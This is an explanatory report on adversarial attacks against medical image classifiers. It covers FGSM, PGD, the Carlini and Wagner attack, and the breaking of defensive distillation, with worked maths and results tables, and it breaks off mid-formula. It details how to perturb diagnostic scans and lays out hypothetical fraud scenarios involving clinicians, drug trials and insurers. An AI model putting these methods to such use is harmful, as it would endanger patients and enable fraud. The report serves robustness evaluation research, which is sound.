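# Carlini and Wagner, spatial and decision-based adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers

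## Diagnostic classifiers and the standard gradient attacks

A diagnostic image classifier is a neural network that takes in a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a diagnosis. Developers train it on thousands of already diagnosed images. An adversarial attack deliberately alters an image so that the network gives a wrong answer, although a doctor would usually see no difference. Most tests of medical classifiers use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD). *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulates nearly sixty papers on attacking medical image models. FGSM, PGD or a close variant appears in about half of them, and the attack devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner appears in five. That attack, spatial attacks (which move pixels instead of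 recolouring them) and decision-based attacks (which use only the model's final answer) each differ from FGSM and PGD in a specific way, so this report explains those two methods first.

### From image to diagnosis

For the network an image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel if the image is in colour. The numbers usually run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Layers of arithmetic turn this list into one raw score for each possible diagnosis, the logit. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write out what happens next. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ on image $x$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

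$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a skin classifier gives "melanoma" a logit of 2.0 and "benign" a logit of 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If an alteration lowers the first logit by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, the logits become 1.4 and 1.6, and the label changes to "benign". So an attacker has to close the gap between the two logits, whatever their absolute sizes.

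Softmax probabilities add to one, which suits a task where each image has exactly one right answer. Chest X-rays often show several findings at once, so a multi-label classifier passes each logit separately through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and compares each probability with its own threshold. Raising the probability of an effusion then does not lower the probability of a pneumothorax.

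What counts as a successful attack depends on whether the classifier detects one disease or several. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked both types. When the only disease was atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), they counted a success if the probability ended up on the wrong side of 0.5. For their 15-disease classifiers, they first tuned a threshold for each disease on a separate set of images, then counted a success only if the model missed every disease present. They ignored its predictions for the other diseases. Under that rule, an attack fails if it hides only one of two diseases, or if it adds three false findings but the model still detects the true one. Counting any changed label as a success would give a much higher success rate for the same images.

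Medical papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A value of 0 means that the model ranks every healthy image above every diseased one, which would not happen by chance.

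### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it while its true label stays the same. Dong and colleagues put this formally. With $x$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the perturbation (the change to each pixel), $f$ for the classifier and $y$ for the true label, the altered image $x' = x + \delta$ must satisfy

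$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and epsilon a limit on it. The limit is there to keep the true label true. Anyone can change a classifier's answer by painting a tumour into the picture, and the classifier would then be right. A small distance is only a stand-in for "a doctor would still read it the same way", and in medicine it is a somewhat shaky one, because the part of the image that decides the diagnosis may be only a few pixels across.

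Two distances recur throughout this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel, regardless of how many others change. The two measures can rank the same pair of alterations in opposite order. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every pixel by 2 of its 255 grey levels, which nobody would notice, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.008 and an L2 distance of about 1.76. Turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which makes it the smaller change by L2 but more than a hundred times larger by L-infinity.

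An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. On a two-class task the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer. On a task with seven kinds of skin lesion, they differ. An attacker may benefit from having a melanoma classified as a benign mole, but not from having it classified as another cancer.

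### FGSM and PGD

Both attacks use the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is (usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$). During training, software computes how the loss would change if each weight in the network changed slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel, and a positive entry means that slightly brightening the pixel increases the loss.

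Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version, which replaces the true label with the target label and changes the plus to a minus, so that the step lowers the loss for the target label.

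Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such faint changes matter because they add up. In a model that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and sums the results, changing every pixel by epsilon, with the sign of its weight, moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than epsilon. With 50,176 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and an epsilon of 2/255, the logit moves by about 3.9, enough to multiply the odds between two classes by roughly fifty. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions cancel out on average. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for this approximation to work. At an epsilon of 0.25, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4%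 of a set of handwritten digits.

Carlini and Wagner remarked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. It also doesn't reliably find the most damaging change within its limit, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and a full step of epsilon can go beyond the region where that description holds.

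PGD takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, most often everything within an L-infinity distance of epsilon. The attacker starts at a random point in that set. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$. For an L-infinity limit, the projection moves any pixel that is more than epsilon from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Without the random start, this attack is the Basic Iterative Method, which many medical papers list separately.

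Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss within the same set $S$. Their experiments used handwritten digits and tiny colour photographs, so applying the conjecture to medical images is an extrapolation. The conjecture also doesn't cover changes outside $S$. For example, a sideways shift of one pixel would not matter to a radiologist, but it can change the values along a rib's edge by far more than any usual epsilon.

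An attack with more steps is not always stronger. Against one of Pal and colleagues' networks for atelectasis, a ResNet, FGSM lowered the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.733, while PGD lowered it only to 0.745. At the same epsilon and with sensible step sizes, PGD should lower the AUROC at least as much as FGSM, so this reversal reflects the settings of the two attacks more than the network.

### What the attacker can see

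The formulas require the gradient, which the attacker can compute only with access to the model's weights, known as white-box access. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks by the information they need. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks that work without the weights, uses the same categories.

A score-based attacker can submit images and read the model's output probabilities or logits. The attacker can then estimate the gradient numerically by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. A decision-based attacker sees only the label, such as "referable retinopathy" or "not referable", which small changes to the image usually don't alter. A transfer attacker doesn't need to query the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to its gradients to create altered images, and relies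 on those images to fool the target, which they often do.

Papers use "black-box" loosely, for all three of these. Dong and colleagues reserve it for attackers who can query the model's probabilities and call pure transfer "no-box", while other medical papers call transfer "black-box". The distinction matters when reading results, because a transfer attack built on a near-copy of the target is much easier than an attack using only labels. The choice of substitute and target can also make a result uninformative. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,500 combinations of attack, model and medical dataset, most of them transfers, but its networks were trained only on everyday photographs, so we can learn little about diagnostic classifiers from its success rates.

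### The 2018 demonstration

Most later medical papers cite *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* as the early demonstration. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on the best-known successes of the time. The first detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral in photographs of the retina (fundoscopy), the second detected pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) in chest X-rays, and the third distinguished melanoma from benign lesions in magnified skin photographs (dermoscopy). All three used ResNet-50, a common network design, and were trained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on public medical data.

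Against each classifier they ran PGD with 20 steps and an epsilon of 0.02, which is about 5 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also ran a patch attack, in which they optimised one conspicuous sticker over the whole training set, at random positions and rotations, until pasting it onto almost any image produced the target class. As a control, they pasted in patches made from the real images that the model had most confidently assigned to that class. In this paper, "black-box" means that the attack was transferred from an independently trained network of the same architecture.

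| Input | Retina: accuracy / AUROC | Chest X-ray: accuracy / AUROC | Skin: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% / 0.910 | 94.9% / 0.937 | 87.6% / 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% / 0.002 | 15.1% / 0.014 | 37.9% / 0.071 |
| Control patch | 78.5% / 0.828 | 92.1% / 0.539 | 67.5% / 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 | 0.00% / 0.000 |
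| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% / 0.000 | 9.7% / 0.004 | 1.37% / 0.000 |

With full access, PGD made the classifiers mislabel every image, with an average confidence that rounds to 100%. The transfer results are perhaps more worrying because they need no access to the target's weights, but they depend on the attacker guessing the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues reply that guessing is easy because nearly all successful medical classifiers of the time were fine-tuned versions of a few public networks. That is a fair reply about architecture, but their experiment does not test a target with a different design, and even with the same design, the target still classified more than a third of the skin images correctly under transferred PGD.

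The control patches reduced accuracy much less than the optimised ones, so covering part of the image explains only some of the effect. On X-rays, the control left accuracy at 92.1% but lowered the AUROC to 0.539, close to chance. Such a gap can arise only when one class greatly outnumbers the other, and it is a reason not to measure an attack by accuracy alone. Finlayson and colleagues judged the PGD images indistinguishable from the originals by eye, but they report no reading test with clinicians.

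The paper is at least as well known for its account of who would have a motive to attack these classifiers. Medical fraud is already common (one estimate it cites puts the cost in the United States at up to $272 billion in 2011), and Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to begin requiring that an algorithm confirm a diagnosis before they pay. A dermatologist paid per procedure could then add noise to photographs of borderline moles so that the software always approved surgery. The paper cites a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years over more than three thousand unnecessary procedures. A drug company could perturb the scans in a clinical trial so that tumours appeared to shrink. An insurer required to cover eye surgery for every confirmed case of retinopathy could perturb mildly positive images so that the classifier labelled them negative.

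Software could detect an attacker who submits another person's image by matching it against the patient's earlier ones, because retinas, chests and patches of skin are nearly as individual as fingerprints. A perturbed copy of the patient's own image still passes that check. Borderline cases also help the attacker, because specialists disagree about them and a reviewer would have trouble calling the software's answer wrong.

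Finlayson and colleagues label all of these scenarios hypothetical. In each, the attacker controls the image and has a reason to change the model's answer, but would seldom have the model's weights. Most of the medical literature uses white-box tests, which assume the attacker has those weights, so it matches these scenarios poorly.

Some researchers doubt that the worst case is the right thing to measure. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) propose estimating how likely a model is to fail under ordinary disturbances such as blur or poor exposure. One of their networks classified 90.68% of images of bowel tissue correctly, but its score under random motion blur was 40.20%. For a hospital that wants to know how the software will behave in routine use, this is surely the more useful number. It does not apply to the dermatologist, who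 chooses the noise deliberately.

### Bounded and minimum-norm attacks

FGSM and PGD are bounded attacks. Someone fixes epsilon in advance, and the attack does as much damage as it can within it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, sets the two problems side by side; in the notation used here they are

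$$\text{bounded:} \quad \max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

$$\text{minimum-norm:} \quad \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

where $p$ is 2 or infinity according to the distance in use. A bounded attack yields one figure for the whole test set, the robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for every image. As Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, point out, one run of this sort gives the robust accuracy at any epsilon, because one need only count the images whose distance exceeds it. If four images fall at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, robust accuracy is 50% at an epsilon of 1.5 and 25% at an epsilon of 3.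 To draw the same curve with PGD one has to run it again for every epsilon.

The whole curve is useful because the curves of two models can cross. One model may resist faint perturbations better but fail sooner as they grow, so the choice of epsilon decides which model looks safer. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found this to be common among models built to resist attack. When they moved epsilon away from the usual leaderboard's fixed value, 17 defences on one set of small photographs changed rank by at least five places under L2 distance, and all ten models on a larger set moved by at least two places under L-infinity. These models classify everyday objects, but the curves of medical image classifiers can cross too.

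Neither type of attack proves that a model is safe. An attack may not find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so every reported distance is an upper bound on the true minimum. Likewise, a better search may succeed on an image where PGD fails.

The Carlini and Wagner attack in its usual form is a minimum-norm attack, which Pintor and colleagues describe as optimising a trade-off between the size of the change and the confidence of the wrong answer. Comparing its success rate directly with that of PGD can mislead. An attack with no cap on distance can succeed on nearly every image because it continues until the label flips, while PGD at a small epsilon has to stay within that limit. A fair comparison needs the same distance measure and either the same epsilon or the full curve of success rate against distance. The name "CW" can also refer to a bounded attack. Ma and colleagues,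 for example, tested a "CW" attack on medical images by running Carlini and Wagner's loss inside PGD under an L-infinity limit.

The Carlini and Wagner attack and most spatial attacks use the model's gradient, although people often group them with decision-based attacks as methods "beyond gradient methods". The Carlini and Wagner attack follows the gradient at every step, and Brendel and colleagues list it with FGSM among the gradient-based attacks. It differs from the standard gradient attacks in what it tries to minimise, while spatial attacks differ in the kind of alteration they make. Of the three, only decision-based attacks do without the model's gradient, since they have only a label to go on. Many of them still estimate the gradient's direction from the labels they get by submitting many images.

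## How the Carlini and Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner built their attack in 2016 to test defensive distillation, a defence that had held up against the attacks then in common use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* starts from the minimum-norm problem of finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Gradient methods can't solve that problem directly, because the label stays the same as the pixels change and then flips all at once, which leaves no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore dropped the requirement that the label must change and used a penalty that shrinks as the label gets closer to changing. They minimised that penalty together with the size of the change to the image.

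### The objective

For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance. The function $g$ is the margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the margin loss relative to the distance. The skin classifier from the previous section gave "melanoma" a logit of 2.0 and "benign" a logit of 1.0. If the target is "benign", the margin loss starts at 1.0 and reaches zero when the two logits are equal.

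The parameter $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far the attack should go past the point where the target class takes the lead. When $\kappa$ is 0, the margin loss is flat once the target leads. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* points out that the attack then only reduces the distance, which pulls the image back towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, where the two logits tie. L-BFGS, an older attack, minimised a similar sum with cross-entropy as the penalty. Cross-entropy never goes flat, so it keeps pushing for more confidence after the label has flipped.

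A slight disturbance can flip the label of an image on the boundary back. Raising kappa makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the next highest by kappa. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) states that the default of 0 gives images close to the boundary and that higher settings generally give images further from it. The extra confidence requires a larger change to the image.

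Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks. They note that an attacker can make an untargeted attack by trying every wrong label as the target and keeping the result closest to the original image. It takes less computation to put the true label $y$ into the formula and minimise $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$.

### Why the penalty uses logits

The choice of penalty had a large effect. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on handwritten digits, each with a random wrong digit as the target. The margin between logits produced an adversarial example every time, while the same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% of attempts. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its changes to the images were about a quarter larger on average.

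Their explanation concerns the constant $c$. When they moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, while its probability barely changed at first and then rose steeply. For one of the weaker penalties, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a very large $c$ to change the image at all, but once the image has changed a little, that same $c$ overwhelms the distance term. With logits, the slope stays roughly constant, so a single value of $c$ can balance the two terms throughout.

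### A worked example

A linear classifier with four pixels and two classes is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the true class leads by a margin of 1, and raising the four pixels lowers that margin at rates of 10, 1, 1 and 1. With weights $w = (10, 1, 1, 1)$, the margin after a change $\delta$ is $1 - w \cdot \delta$. Suppose also that all four pixels start at mid-grey, so none of them can reach black or white.

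The smallest L2 change is $\delta = w/103$, where 103 is the sum of the squared weights. It points along $w$ because that direction lowers the margin most per unit of L2 length. The first pixel rises by 0.097 and the others by less than 0.01 each. FGSM has to change every pixel by $1/13$, because the four weights add up to 13.

| Attack | Change to the four pixels | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
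|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 change | 0.097, 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Smallest sufficient FGSM step | 0.077, 0.077, 0.077, 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.077 |

Each attack makes the smaller change when measured by its own distance. FGSM's change is more than 50% larger than the L2 attack's when measured by L2, while the L2 attack's change is about 25% larger when measured by L-infinity. Reporting only one of these distances therefore favours one of the attacks.

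The example also shows the effect of $c$. With kappa at 0, the objective is $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,(1 - w \cdot \delta)$ for as long as the true class leads. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\delta = (c/2)\,w$, which lowers the margin by $51.5c$. At $c = 0.01$, the best solution moves the image by only 0.051 and leaves a margin of 0.485. Running the optimiser longer won't change the label, because a larger change to the image would increase the distance term by more than it reduced the margin term. The solution reaches the boundary only when $c$ is $2/103$, or about 0.0194. If the attacker wants a lead of 0.5 and sets kappa to 0.5, the required $c$ rises to about 0.029 and the length of the change to 0.148.

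For any $c$ above 0.0194, the exact minimum in this example remains on the boundary. In a curved network, however, a very large $c$ tends to work badly, because the first steps move in whichever direction flips the label soonest and the optimiser may settle on a poor solution far from the original. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. It always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but changed the images more than necessary.

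They therefore search for $c$ separately for each image. They try a smaller value if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails, narrowing the range each time, and keep the smallest $c$ that works. The resulting change was within 5% of the best found at any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

### Keeping the pixels valid

A pixel cannot be darker than 0 or brighter than 1. PGD deals with this by clipping after each step, but clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because it changes the image without their knowledge. Carlini and Wagner instead rewrote each pixel in terms of a new variable $u_i$ that can take any value:

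$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. A $u_i$ of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel value of 0.5, 2 gives 0.98 and −2 gives 0.02. The optimiser can therefore set $u$ to any value and still produce a valid image.

This makes very dark and very bright pixels harder to change. A small change in $u_i$ moves a mid-grey pixel by half that change, but moves a pixel at 0.01 by only about a fiftieth of it. A pixel that starts at exactly 0, like many in the black surround of a retinal photograph, would need an infinite $u_i$, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than one half.

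Carlini and Wagner minimise the objective with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took much longer. To avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, the attack can also restart from random points near the original image, no further away than the best adversarial example so far.

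The last step, which many earlier attacks skipped, deals with rounding. The optimiser works with continuous values, but an ordinary image file stores whole grey levels from 0 to 255. Rounding rarely undoes an FGSM attack with an epsilon of 0.1, but it can undo an attack whose changes are smaller than a grey level. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image and, if the label flips back, adjust single pixels until the attack works again. They counted only rounded images as successes.

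### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L2 version is the one most people mean by "the Carlini and Wagner attack", but the paper contains two others.

L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes. Because it changes only in whole steps, gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The L0 version of the attack first runs the L2 attack over the whole image, then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at that pixel. It restores the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution to its original value, freezes it there, and runs the L2 attack again on the rest. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then keeps the set of pixels from the last success. The procedure could not shrink this set further, but a different, smaller set may exist.

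L-infinity distance causes a different problem. It depends only on the pixel with the largest change, so its gradient ignores all the others. If two pixels have changed by nearly the same amount, the optimiser reduces the larger, lets the other grow past it, reduces that one, and goes back and forth without progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

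$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot g(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1. Whenever every change is below $\tau$, the attack multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and solves the problem again, starting from the previous solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below $\tau$.

### Results on undefended networks

On Inception v3, a network for everyday photographs, the L2 version of the attack flipped every label with an average distance of 0.32. Shifting about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 values by one grey level each gives the same distance. DeepFool, the best earlier L2 attack in the comparison, needed 0.91.

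The L-infinity results only partly support the paper's claim that its attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)". In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, the new attack, FGSM and iterated FGSM all had an average distortion of 0.004, about one grey level. On small colour photographs with the easiest target label, iterated FGSM did slightly better than the new attack, with an average of 0.0078 against 0.0092. The new attack was clearly better with harder targets. With random targets on Inception v3, it always succeeded, with an average distortion of 0.006, while FGSM succeeded on 2% of images. Most published attacks on diagnostic classifiers are untargeted or involve only two classes, where the L-infinity version had the least advantage.

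### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that needs no adversarial examples. The developer trains a first network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

That network then labels the training images with probabilities, perhaps 80% "seven" and 20% "one", instead of a single answer. The developer trains a second network of the same shape on these softer labels, again at temperature $T$, and sets $T$ back to 1 when the network is in use. Papernot and colleagues reported that this defense cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% on one network and shrank the gradients attackers rely on by a factor of $10^{30}$. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness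 of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defense also stopped FGSM.

The tiny gradients explain both the apparent success and its collapse. During training the network's logits get divided by $T$, so the network learns to make them about $T$ times larger. With $T$ at 100, Carlini and Wagner measured the summed size of the logits at 482 on average, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. Once the division stops, the softmax receives huge inputs and returns a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class and almost exactly 0 for the rest. The gradient of the cross-entropy contains these probabilities as factors:

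$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If $p_y$ rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, the whole gradient is zero, so FGSM returns the original image.

The margin loss contains no probabilities, so its gradient does not vanish under distillation. Multiplying the weights and the margin in the four-pixel example by 100 imitates distillation. The rival class's probability falls from 0.27 to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to store accurately. But the boundary does not move, so the smallest L2 change is still 0.099. The only difference for the attacker is that the required $c$ is 100 times smaller, and the search finds it automatically.

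Using logits was not enough by itself. Papernot and colleagues had first tested the defence with an attack that picks individual pixels to change, and this attack still failed when it used logits because it weighted every class's logit equally. Distillation magnifies changes in the logits of very unlikely classes, and those changes influenced which pixels the attack chose. The margin loss ignores them because it compares the target class's logit only with the highest logit among the other classes.

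All three versions of the new attack succeeded on every image against distilled networks for digits and small colour photographs. With random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on the photographs. The distance on the photographs nearly doubled, which is more than the paper's description of the defence as adding "almost no value" suggests, although 0.60 is still a very small change. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 on the digits made no difference to the distance (the correlation was −0.05), whereas the older attack's success rate had fallen steadily as the temperature rose.

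Carlini and Wagner (2016) had already found a simpler repair in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They took the older pixel-picking attack, divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and made two smaller adjustments. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same division does not make FGSM work, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes this failure as unexplained.

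The attack also broke defensive distillation without using the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary network with kappa raised, then tested the resulting images on the distilled network. At a kappa of 40, essentially all of them transferred. For transfer between two ordinary networks, a kappa of about 20 was enough. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

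Researchers call this failure gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer finds them. Defenses developed after distillation have had the same problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a defended network that classified 93.52% of ordinary images correctly. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 89.48%. When they replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits, accuracy fell to zero. A medical classifier that resists FGSM and PGD may also be masking its gradients.

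### PGD with the margin loss

"CW" is also the name of a bounded attack that uses PGD with the margin loss in place of cross-entropy. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) calls this attack PGDCW, which is clearer. Ma and colleagues ran it for 20 steps, each a tenth of epsilon in size, and credited the idea to Mądry and colleagues.

The hybrid keeps the resistance to saturated probabilities, which was decisive against distillation. It also takes little compute, and its results can be compared directly with those of PGD at the same epsilon. It no longer searches for the smallest change, so it drops the distance term, $c$ and the tanh variable.

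Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss does matter on networks with many classes. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended networks, most of them for small images of everyday objects or for handwritten digits. With the best of their standard settings, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. For networks defended against L2 changes, results differed only marginally between the two losses.

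With two classes the gain nearly vanishes, for a simple reason. Let $m$ be the true class's logit minus its rival's. Cross-entropy then equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -p_r\,\nabla_x m$$

where $p_r$ is the rival's probability. The margin loss has the same gradient without the factor $p_r$. Under an L-infinity limit PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't alter a sign. From the same starting point the two attacks therefore take identical steps, unless $p_r$ rounds to zero or the margin loss goes flat because the rival already leads by kappa. Ma and colleagues' three main tasks each had two classes, and they gave PGD and "CW" the same number and size of steps. Similar results from the two are to be expected there, and they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

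### Cost

In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of the search for $c$ with 10,000 steps of Adam in each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. The PGD attack in Finlayson and colleagues' demonstration used 20. Fewer steps would usually have been nearly enough for Carlini and Wagner, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. They reported that their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which matters little to someone altering a single scan for money. But that time is an obstacle for a researcher with 10,000 test images, who has a reason to cut the number of steps or use the PGD hybrid.

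Cutting the steps weakens the attack. *AttackBench* ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. It scored each attack against the smallest change that any of them found for each image, with 100% meaning that the attack matched the best result every time. On small colour photographs, the five best L2 attacks scored between 90.8% and 92.9%, and Carlini and Wagner's was not among them. Their L-infinity version scored 62.5%, about the same as FGSM (62.9%), and failed to flip the label on 13.8% of images. The cap penalises an attack designed for a long search, so these scores do not measure what it would reach with its full number of steps. Withstanding a short "CW" run is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

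### Precursors and successors

DeepFool came slightly earlier than the Carlini and Wagner attack and is much faster. It treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes. In the four-pixel example, it would find the smallest L2 change in one step. On nonlinear networks, it stops at the first adversarial example it finds and does not then try to shrink the change, which is probably why its distance on Inception v3 was almost three times as large.

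The elastic-net attack, from *EAD* (2017), adds a penalty on the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels and, according to *EAD*, can also improve transfer to other networks. An attacker facing a detector can likewise add a penalty on the detector's score.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary), by Croce and Hein, is also a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the boundary, and it needs no search over $c$. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, a set of four attacks they proposed in 2020 as a minimum test for any new defence. Two of the others are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of twice epsilon, and if progress has stalled at a fixed checkpoint, they halve the step and return to the best image so far. The fourth, Square Attack, is score-based and uses no gradients.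 An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes the model to misclassify it.

Combining the four attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On one defended network, FAB changed no answers and left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and all four together reduced it to 18.50%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defended networks without random components, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

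One of the two PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a descendant of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

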